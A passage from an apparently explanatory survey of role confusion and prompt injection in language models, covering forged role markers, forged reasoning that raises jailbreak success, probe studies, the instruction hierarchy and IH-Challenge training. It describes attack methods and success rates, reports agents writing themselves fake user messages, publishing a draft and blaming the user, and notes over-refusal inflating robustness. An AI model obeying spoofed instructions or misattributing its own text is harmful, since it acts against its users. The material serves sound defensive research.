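Zhan and colleagues propose a more complete version of the defense. The software tokenizes untrusted text separately, with a tokenizer that can't produce any of the marker tokens, and passes the resulting token IDs straight to the model. If it turned them back into text and tokenized the whole prompt again, forged markers would become special tokens. The method changed no tokens in 562 ordinary tool results from the two benchmarks. Agents completed 69.0% of their users' tasks with the defense and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, but the test was too small to reliably detect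 a change of less than about 14 points.

Even a complete version of the defense blocks only the part of the attack that depends on special tokens. In the Split condition, 39.7% of the direct harm attacks on Llama-3.1 and 75.3% of those on Qwen3-8B still succeeded. Attackers who search for other spellings of the markers regain most of the lost success rate, coming within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended direct harm attack.

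All of these measurements come from open models on servers that the deployer controls. A hosted service that accepts only text may reject marker strings or encode them as ordinary tokens, and an outsider can't compare the two encodings there. Such a service can still be vulnerable to the text of a forged marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that markers made only of ordinary tokens still fool hosted frontier models when the words inside them also read like a user's request.

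## How models decide who is speaking

Forged markers made of ordinary tokens can make many models misidentify the sender of a message, so these models must use other cues besides genuine special tokens. Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model attributes text to a source other than its labeled one. Role spoofing is writing text to cause this mistake, for example by making part of a web page look like a request from the user.

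### A rule that would work

To identify the source of a piece of text correctly, a model should find the last genuine special token before it that opens a message, and read the role name after that token. In a tool result that name is "tool", even if the text resembles a user's request. An attacker can't defeat this rule by typing a marker, as long as the software encodes typed markers as ordinary tokens.

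Edelman and colleagues prove that two transformer layers with one attention head each are enough to follow the rule. In the first layer, each token attends to the token just before it, so a role name's representation encodes whether a real start marker came immediately before. The second layer finds the latest role name marked as following a real start marker and copies its value. A number η sets how much a forged start marker counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a real one).

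With other settings, the same two layers ignore markers and judge the sender from the words. Each word x gets the score

log [p_user(x) / p_tool(x)],

which is positive if the word is more common in user messages than in tool results. The model then averages the scores of the text just before its reply. The three rules give these results:

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading words | Forged marker | Both |
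|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the words | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Latest marker, real or forged | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Latest real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The first row holds with high probability if the two roles use sufficiently different words. All three rules work in ordinary conversations, so a model can perform well in training without learning the correct one. If a conversation contains no forged markers, every value of η produces identical activations and answers, so training on such conversations can't move η toward 0.

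### Why ordinary training does not settle the question

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the same problem for markers and style. Suppose a model must decide whether a message comes from the user or from a tool. The marker cue m is +1 if the marker names the user and −1 if it names a tool. The style cue s is +1 if the text reads like a user's message and −1 if it reads like a tool's output. The model combines them with weights a and b:

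z = a·m + b·s, and P(user) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In ordinary training conversations, the marker and the style of the text indicate the same role (m = s), so z = (a + b)·m and only the sum of the weights matters. A model with a = 3 and b = 1 and a model with a = 1 and b = 3 both give the correct role a probability of 98.2%, so tests on ordinary conversations could not distinguish them. In a prompt injection, the marker names a tool (m = −1) but the text reads like a user's message (s = +1), so z = b − a. The first model gives the user a probability of 11.9%, and the second gives 88.1%.

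Further training on the same kind of data would not help either. Since the cues are always equal, each step of gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. Pretraining data includes a lot of text in recognizable styles but few role markers, so the model could easily start with more weight on style and keep it.

Real models have many more cues, and these sometimes conflict in real conversations, such as when a user message is a pasted data file. Each conflict shifts the balance slightly toward the marker. A developer can add more conflicts on purpose, but they determine only the balance between the conflicting cues.

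### Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated which cues models learn when developers train them to separate roles. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples and repeated the main tests on Gemma-2-9b. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user message was either data for that task or another instruction. One system message was an instruction to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, so the correct reply to the user message "What if humans could live forever?" was "Hypothetical". The training set contained no attacks, so the model could not resist later attacks by recalling similar ones from training.

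The fine-tuned Llama model resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%, but only 33% of two others. To find out what it had learned, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The replies stayed largely the same, although a model that followed the roles would have switched tasks. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as grammar checking, as the instruction, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance on the two difficult sets from 33% to 96% and 72%.

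The retrained model took a different shortcut and relied on how close text was to the start of the input. On a simple password test, it always answered correctly when the main instruction came first. Accuracy fell below 50% when one general sentence about being an AI assistant came before that instruction. General sentences after the instruction lowered accuracy much less.

The added sentences changed both the meaning of the prompt and how far the instruction was from the start. To isolate the effect of distance, Wang and colleagues inserted blank tokens in one test and, in another, changed only the position numbers, which encode where each token is in the sequence. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system message as an instruction as the distance grew, even though the message's words and marker were unchanged.

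They suggest that pretraining gives models strong mechanisms for recognizing the first tokens of a text and weaker ones for role markers, which are rare in pretraining data. Training the markers' own vectors along with the rest changed Llama's resistance to the four sets of attacks by −1 to +3 points. Leaving a gap in the position numbers between roles helped more ("Marking the source of text inside the model" covers such methods).

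Another of their tests suggests that training against attacks can make a model less sensitive to roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the instruction hierarchy, the policy that instructions from higher-ranking roles take precedence in a conflict. They then inserted a sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions. The system message has the authority to lift the restrictions, but a user does not. The original model refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2%, so it was apparently reacting to the sentence and not to its source. The tests used old models and small training sets, so the results do not show that large companies' training has the same flaws.

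### Measuring role with probes

A model that follows a command in a tool result may have misclassified the command as the user's, or it may have classified the source correctly and followed the command anyway. Its reply looks the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues therefore used a linear probe to look for the model's estimate of the source in its activations.

They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only how the markers affect the activations. For each token in a new text, the probe gives the probability of each role.

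The researchers first applied the probe to a gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's text scored 3% and the final answers 5%. With all markers removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside one user message, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four models. The researchers compared how the user's text scored with the correct markers and when the whole conversation was marked as a tool result:

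| Model | Correct markers: read as user | Marked as tool result: read as user | Marked as tool result: read as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The marker raised the tool reading in every model, but the style of the text had a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents "tagged as a role" and "sounds like a role" in largely the same way.

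The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The probe reads one set of directions in the activations, and the model could store the genuine role elsewhere. The test passages also contained whole conversations, where the alternating questions and answers themselves suggest more than one speaker.

A readable signal in a model's activations does not guarantee that the model acts on it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of the conflicts, but its activations still contained a readable signal about how it would resolve them, so the failure was not due to the lack of any internal signal about the conflict.

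For system messages, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system message inserted at token 100 scored about 5%. This fits what Wang and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma by a different method. The effect of position may help explain why later parts of a long system prompt lose influence.

### Forged reasoning

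A model is supposed to trust its own reasoning, so if it mistakes someone else's text for that reasoning, it may act on the text without checking it. Ye and colleagues tested this by having another model write passages that imitated the target model's reasoning style and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They added each passage to the request in an ordinary user message, without forged markers.

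Six OpenAI models had attack success rates between 0% and 4% on 313 harmful requests. Adding passages of forged reasoning raised the rate above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. With the passages, three models from other companies had rates between 74% and 92%. The passages also made agents more likely to obey a command hidden in a web page to upload a file of secrets. Most agents obeyed the command alone no more than 2% of the time, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed it 26% of the time. Placing forged reasoning next to the command raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every agent.

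The style of the passages mattered far more than the quality of their arguments. When the researchers made the arguments absurd, so that permission depended on an irrelevant fact about the user, the passages succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible versions. When they kept the arguments but rewrote the passages in ordinary prose, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

They also changed parts of the style separately on gpt-oss-20b:

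| Change to the forged passage | Read as reasoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Different pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One common two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped phrases turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style removed | 20% | 10% |

The attack success rate and the probe's reading both fell at each step. The 61% success rate in the first row is lower than the 80%-plus rate reported for the same model in the main test, so the differences between rows are more informative than the exact rates.

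### Does confusion predict obedience?

Across 626 forged passages, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90% in the group with the highest. Ye and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary prompt injections. They placed the same command in web pages, surrounded by 212 different texts, some of which described the command as the user's words, a tool's output or an assistant's message. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest.

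The scores cover only the words of the command, which never changed, and researchers can calculate them before the model replies. The scores also predicted success among texts that claimed the same role. After adjusting for the claimed role, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high when the score was 10 points higher.

This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the attack, but weaker evidence that confusion causes the obedience. Some of the surrounding texts could raise the score and also make the command more compelling for another reason. A stronger test would keep the text the same, change the activations along the probe's directions, and measure whether the model obeyed more often.

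Cues other than style also mattered. The texts with the highest user scores imitated the headers that various models use for user messages. Texts that presented the command as the user's made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%. Even a plain statement that a passage came from the user could raise its score.

Ye and colleagues argue that training models to recognize known attacks is a poor substitute for correct role perception. A model that can't distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation can resist the imitation only by relying less on all reasoning, including its own. That would make the reasoning less useful to the model and less informative to people who read it to understand the model's behavior.

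### Asking a model who said what

Edelman and colleagues measured the effects of content and structure separately. They chose a short piece of text that appeared only once in a conversation, asked models whether the message containing it was a tool result, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

One version joined several real messages into a single message without markers between them, then asked about a part that came from a different role. A model gets this wrong if it judges by content. The other version filled every message with random web text, so the words gave no clue to the sender, and placed forged markers around part of a message to test whether the model would treat them as real.

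Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost always right about misleading content but often wrong about forged markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with forged markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are only a rough guide to how the models compare. But the errors on random web text show that forged markers can mislead a model even when the style of the text does not.

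### What training against one cue does to another

To find out how such habits might develop, Edelman and colleagues trained a very small transformer on artificial conversations. User messages and tool results contained the same words at different frequencies, and the correct reply depended on which of the two had come before. Training had three phases:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers, and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
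2. In instruction tuning, every message had real special tokens around it.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained a message with the wrong role's word frequencies, followed by the correct reply.

After the second phase, the model handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored forged markers, but misleading words still caused errors. After the third, it handled misleading words correctly but began to follow forged markers. An attack that combined misleading words with forged markers worked after both phases, though it was slightly less successful after the third. The model's attention likewise shifted from nearby words to the latest role name after any marker, real or forged.

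The third phase made the words unreliable, which encouraged the model to rely on structure. But it included no forged markers, so it did not train the model to prefer real markers to forged ones. Pretraining had already made markers written in ordinary tokens a useful cue.

A test on Qwen3.5-27B produced a similar split. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on forged markers, then tested both on attacks that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each copy identified the sender correctly:

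| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training on one kind of attack therefore gave little protection against the other. This may explain how a model can resist many familiar prompt injections and still fail when an attacker imitates the structure of a conversation. Training did generalize within one kind of attack, as the last column shows. The model learned to reject forgeries of Qwen's own marker format, even though the training examples did not include that format. The table does not include a copy trained on both kinds of attack.

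### Injected requests compared with real ones

A low attack success rate can mean that a model recognized that a request was not from the user. It can also mean that the model would have refused the request from anyone, or tried to carry it out and failed. Edelman and colleagues separated these possibilities with a control. They chose more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's workspace tasks. In the control, the user asked for the first task, waited for the agent to finish, and then asked for the attacker's task as well. In the injection, the user asked only for the first task, and the request for the second was hidden in a tool result, where it imitated the rest of the conversation up to a new user message. The agents completed the attacker's task at these rates:

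| Model | Tool result asked (injection) | User asked (control) | Injection as a share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |

Neither Claude Opus 5 nor Gemini 3 Pro distinguished well between real user requests and forged ones. Opus 5 looks about twice as safe in the injection column, but the control shows that it was also much less likely to do these tasks for a real user. (The figure above 100% is within the margin of error.) Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did the tasks about a third less often when the request was forged, so they distinguished between the two at least somewhat.

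The attacker in this test had more freedom than attackers have in many real systems, because the software passed the injected text to the model exactly as written, including line breaks and quotation marks. AgentDojo normally rewrites tool results as YAML, a data format, which changes some of those characters. The attacker could not insert special tokens in either case, because the software split any typed marker into ordinary tokens.

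With the normal YAML format, the attack still succeeded 86.6% as often as the control on GPT-5.4, but it did not work on Claude Opus 5. With JSON and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, it succeeded 82.6% as often as the control on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% as often on Opus 5. The format of the tool result can therefore make a large difference to one attack, but developers can't rely on escaping alone to block role spoofing.

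Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test in which the user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same pool and each required only one more action. The attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six models, including Claude Opus 5. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, although it had shown almost no resistance in AgentDojo.

### Three accounts of role confusion

Ye and colleagues found that style overrides the marker. The experiments on forged markers seem to show the opposite, since attacks on three of four open models worked far better with real special tokens than with the same text in ordinary tokens (the identity gap). Edelman and colleagues propose that models use a mixture of cues that varies from model to model.

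If models rely mainly on style, that would explain why they still recognize reasoning without its markers and why forged reasoning fails after a rewrite. But style can't explain the identity gap, because it was identical in the two conditions, or why forged markers cause mistakes in random web text.

A dominant special token would explain the identity gap but not most of the other results. Forged reasoning works without any markers. Edelman and colleagues' forged conversations contained only ordinary tokens, yet they worked nearly as well as real requests on four of six hosted models. A substantial share of attacks also succeeded without special tokens in the experiments that measured the identity gap.

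Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment kept constant. Ye and colleagues changed the style of forged reasoning but not the genuine markers, while the researchers who measured the identity gap changed the tokens but not the words. Each experiment shows that the cue it varied matters, but not that it matters more than the one kept constant.

The mixture account fits these results best, and a large study of conflicting instructions also supports it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, sent the same instructions to 14 open models in different positions, roles and messages, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, the first won between 72% and 95% of the time, compared with between 23% and 63% when they were in separate messages. So the models did respond to real message boundaries.

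The role itself mattered much more in some models than in others. When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen 3 models followed the operator's 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which received the operator's instruction in the developer message, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. These figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction. If all usable replies count, the gpt-oss rates fall to 35% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger one. The larger model's rate is still well above the roughly 30% for a Qwen model of similar size.

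Gpt-oss also responded to the role when the instruction came last. It then followed a developer message about 88% of the time, and the same words with a label in a user message 54% to 63% of the time. This limits what the probe readings on gpt-oss can show, because genuine markers can strongly affect which instruction the model follows even if style has more influence on the probe.

The role did not always help. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction placed first did 6 to 49 points worse in the system or developer message than as labeled text in a user message, for every model. Laddha and colleagues point out that the templates put the tool descriptions in that same message, so their position, not the role, may be the cause.

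A change of language can be a cue. According to *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 points.

The mixture account's weakness is that it can fit almost any result. To be useful, it has to predict how a particular model will behave in a new situation. That may be difficult, since Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted role spoofing more than the other models in one test and hardly at all in another. The mixture may depend on the task as well as the model.

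One experiment could test all three accounts. Researchers would place the same request in a tool result and vary both its boundary (none, a forged marker in ordinary tokens, or real special tokens) and its style (like a user's message or neutral), giving six conditions. They would ask the model who sent the request and, in a separate run, measure whether it obeyed. In a control condition, the user would actually make the request. If style dominates, the kind of boundary should make little difference. If the special token dominates, only real special tokens should cause many mistakes. If models use a mixture, both should matter, and the size of each effect in one set of tasks should predict how well attacks work in another.

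The researchers would need open models for this test, and they should run it with reasoning on and off, since reasoning changed how much Qwen3-8B relied on special tokens.

### Mistaken attribution in deployed agents

Users of coding agents have reported similar mistakes when nobody was attacking the system. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), Dwyer described asking Anthropic's coding agent to find the worst typos in a draft article. The agent found five, wrote itself a message saying that they were intentional and that it should deploy, and then published the draft. When Dwyer asked what had happened, the agent said that Dwyer had written the message.

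*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected similar experiences from other users. In one, the agent asked whether it should commit its progress and treated its own question as approval. Dwyer suspected that the harness, the software around the model, was labeling the model's internal messages as the user's. Some readers doubted this because they had seen the same behavior in other interfaces and with other models. The mix-ups seemed to happen more often as conversations approached the limit of the model's context window.

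Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs, sometimes wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" and then followed them. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. "Human:" is Anthropic's old label for the user's turn, but it is unclear from the reports whether this is related to the mistake.

In May 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that an agent had acted on messages the user never sent, including one that chose between options the agent had offered. Cursor's staff traced this to two faults. The software sometimes added a message telling the model to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete. The model also repeated the tags that Cursor puts around user messages. Because the software did not escape these tags, the repeated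 text could look like a real message.

If the harness puts an unwanted message after a genuine user marker, a model that attributes it to the user is following the correct rule, and the harness is at fault. If the model writes a false user message inside its own reply and then obeys it, the model has mistaken its own text for the user's. A transcript can look the same in both cases, so finding the cause requires a record of the actual tokens. The reports from Claude Code users don't include one. They also can't show how common the problem is, because people mainly report it when the agent does something they didn't want.

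Cursor's staff later said that the unwanted continuation messages should be much less common in newer versions. They were still working on the false user messages and could not say when they would fix them.

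## Training models to rank instructions by role

Even a model that correctly identifies who sent each message needs a policy for conflicting instructions. Under the instruction hierarchy, the model follows the instruction from the role with more privilege. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this policy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and trained a model to follow it. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

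Ranking instructions by role could help against several kinds of attack, because each involves a conflict between instructions of different ranks. In a jailbreak, the user's request conflicts with a safety rule. When a user tries to extract a confidential system prompt, the request conflicts with an instruction to keep it secret. In a prompt injection, text in a tool result conflicts with the user's request.

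### A rule for conflicting instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the policy as a rule about sets of replies. The rule starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from the highest privilege to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that would satisfy role i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

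A lower-ranking role can therefore narrow the set of acceptable replies, but it can't bring back a reply that a higher-ranking role has excluded.

Suppose a system message gives the model a secret PIN, 1234, and forbids revealing it. B₁ then contains every reply without the PIN. If the user asks for a limerick about someone who forgot a PIN, B₂ contains the many limericks that satisfy both messages. If the user asks for the PIN, every reply that satisfies the request contains 1234, so none of them is in B₁. The rule therefore skips the request, and B₂ is the same as B₁. That set includes a polite refusal, but it also includes a recipe for apple pie, and the rule treats both as acceptable.

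The rule gives a strange result when one message mixes both kinds of request. If the user asks for a limerick that ends with the PIN, no acceptable reply satisfies the whole message, so a model following the rule ignores all of it, including the request for a limerick. Most people would prefer a limerick without the PIN. To write one, the model has to split the message into two instructions and apply the rule to each. Guo and colleagues probably intend this, since they describe the model as ignoring conflicting instructions, not whole messages, but their formula doesn't specify how to divide a message.

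The result also depends on what counts as revealing the PIN. A reply that gives the first two digits in one sentence and the last two in another does not contain "1234". OpenAI's published policy would rule out that reply, because it treats an instruction as conflicting if it goes against the implied intent of a higher-ranking one.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its version of the hierarchy the chain of command. As of November 24, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* listed no version of the Model Spec newer than October 2026. According to Newsroom America, the chain of command is now part of a section on faithfulness to human intent. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

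The October 2025 edition described the mechanics in detail. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates between these editions, and both mainly covered other subjects, such as teenage users. In the 2025 edition, instructions had five levels of authority, and some text had none:

| Level | Source of the instructions | What could override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
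| System | The Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Root |
| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | User messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Other defaults in the Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, quoted text, images, attachments | Not applicable, unless a higher level delegated authority |

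Until September 2025, the top level of the Spec had the same authority as system messages. OpenAI then moved the top level, called root, above system messages, so that no message in a conversation could override a root rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse a request that a root rule prohibits. This limits what an attacker should gain from a forged system message, because even a genuine one could not override a root rule.

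To apply the ranking, the model collects every instruction that might be relevant and gives each one the level of the message or section that contains it. It then discards an instruction if it conflicts with an applicable higher-ranking one, if a later instruction at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. An instruction that has itself been overridden is not applicable. For example, if the system message requires English, the developer asks for a poem in French, and the user asks for a recipe in English, the system message overrides the developer's instruction, so the developer's instruction shouldn't block the user's.

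The chain of command and the set rule treat tool results differently. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page tells AI models to include a link to another site. A summary with the link would satisfy both instructions, so the set rule, read literally, would have the model add it. Under the chain of command, the model should leave the link out, because a web page has no authority of its own.

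A higher-ranking instruction can delegate some authority to text that otherwise has none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them only for style. The preferences include a closing phrase, which the model should use, and a demand for shipping discounts, which it should refuse.

Delegation can also be implicit. If a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, the agent should normally follow the instructions in the project's files, since the user would expect it to. The model has to judge how much the user knows about and controls a source. OpenAI trusts an instruction file in the current project more than a text file in a downloads folder, and does not trust a random web page.

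OpenAI prefers putting untrusted data in a dedicated untrusted_text block, where available, over using formats such as JSON. But people often paste text without marking it. In another example, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line asks the model to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask the user about the last line.

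All of that text is in a genuine user message, so a model that relied only on the role marker would forward the emails. The model has to use the wording and context to detect that the last line probably isn't the user's own request. Role spoofing exploits the same cues, so teaching models to ignore style altogether can't solve the problem.

### Conflicts that code can grade

OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully match it. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built the IH-Challenge dataset to train models to follow the hierarchy more reliably. They identified several difficulties with this kind of training. A model may fail because the task is hard, even if it ranks the instructions correctly. Judge models can misread a subtle conflict and reward the wrong reply. A model can also often score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

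The tasks are deliberately simple. Each has a fixed higher-ranking message, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The program checks only whether the reply follows the higher-ranking instruction, so it remains valid whatever an attacker writes in the slot.

Guo and colleagues give an example of the judge errors they wanted to avoid. A system message allowed only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and a developer message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge scored the attack as successful.

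Some tasks have a single constraint, such as keeping a PIN secret, writing valid JSON or including the word "kiwi". Others combine two to six such constraints. In another group, the model has to find something in the lower-ranking message, such as the last city mentioned, and report it in a strict format. The dataset also includes harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them.

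A second model, which has had no safety training, writes the attacks. It reads the higher-ranking instructions, proposes a message for the slot, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the grader's verdict. Once it stops or runs out of attempts, the last message becomes a training example. The model being trained writes several replies, the grader scores them, and reinforcement learning makes successful replies more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that is becoming more robust.

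### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, with some ordinary tasks mixed in to preserve its other abilities. The main results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people who could adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behavior, measured with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
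| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

Scores on graduate-level science and competition math hardly changed. A measure of whether users would like the style of the replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40, so the training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat.

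Safety improved even though the training tasks contained no judgments about harmful requests. The researchers put a written safety policy in the system message, so an unsafe request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, and the trained model handled such conflicts better. Its helpfulness in these conversations stayed about the same or improved.

The human test is the strongest evidence of robustness in the table. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people, let them refine their attacks, and usually offered a shared bounty of $510 for each pairing of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). The success rate against the trained model fell to 7.1% when a second copy of it checked each reply for violations.

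Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a fixed copy of the defender. The attacker's success rate climbed throughout training, even though the defender scored perfectly on the fixed set of prompt injections.

Refusing too much can also contribute to a high robustness score. When the researchers left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's score on permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive questions fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

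Performance on conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve at all. Both kinds of message usually read like instructions from an operator, so a model that relied on style would be especially likely to confuse them. The experiment does not test this explanation.

### Fake system messages

Guo and colleagues also tested an attack that the model had not seen in training. The attacker writes a user message that looks like a conversation history, with new "system instructions" and priority numbers. These fake instructions are presented as outranking the original system message, and they tell the model to reveal the PIN. The trained model resisted these messages significantly better than the original model did.

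The test measures whether the model keeps the PIN secret, which it can do without recognizing the forgery. A model might attribute the fake instructions to the system and still protect the PIN because it has learned to protect every secret. To rule this out, researchers would need a control in which a later, genuine system message permits disclosing the PIN. A model that tracks where instructions come from should reveal the PIN in the control but not in the attack.

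The fake messages also used ordinary text labels, so the test doesn't measure resistance to forged special tokens. In the dataset's published examples, the higher-ranking message always comes first, so a model could score well by treating the earliest instruction as the most important. Wang and colleagues found this shortcut when they trained smaller models to separate roles.

### Two instructions that operate on each other

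Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, argue that existing training sets lack an important kind of conflict, the kind between two goals. They divide a task into a goal, which is what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how to do it. In "Summarize this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. OpenAI's IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite contain only conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal.

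Chen and colleagues created conflicts between goals by writing pairs of instructions that each tell the model to process the other message. In one pair, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message asks it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The correct reply is the user's message inside the tags. Each instruction comes with a Python function that carries it out, so code can produce both the correct and the incorrect reply. This method produced 9,544 training examples.

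These examples pair the instructions in both orders, so an instruction the model should follow in one example can be data in another. This keeps the model from learning a shortcut based on content, such as that adding tags always takes priority over changing letters. The model can still learn that the first message takes priority, because the system message comes before the user's.

Chen and colleagues measured the result with the conflict resistance rate:

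conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance on the same task without one.

A model that scores 80% without a conflict and 60% with one has a rate of 75%. Training on the new examples raised the average rate by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. The tests covered rule following, safety, tool use and several languages, while the training examples were all English text-processing tasks. In one test, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command from a project's README file. The trained model summarized the project and asked before installing anything.

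Adding the new examples to 6,306 examples from HieraSuite also improved performance by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. But the combined set had 15,850 examples, more than twice as many, so some of this gain may come from the extra training. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points in every comparison.

In a few cases the conflict resistance rate rose above 100%, which means the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and recommend adding examples without conflicts, as IH-Challenge does. They did not test attacks designed specifically against the trained models.

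### More ranks than roles

A fixed set of roles may be too coarse for agents. A company's assistant might receive instructions from an administrator, a project manager and a guest in the same group chat, and all three would count as users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can follow a ranking that the prompt defines. They put a text tag with a privilege number around each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict.

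Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the coding half, the model has to write a working program while following style instructions, some of which conflict. One might require two-space indentation and another tabs. None of the instructions is disguised, so the benchmark tests whether a model can rank instructions but not whether it can resist deception.

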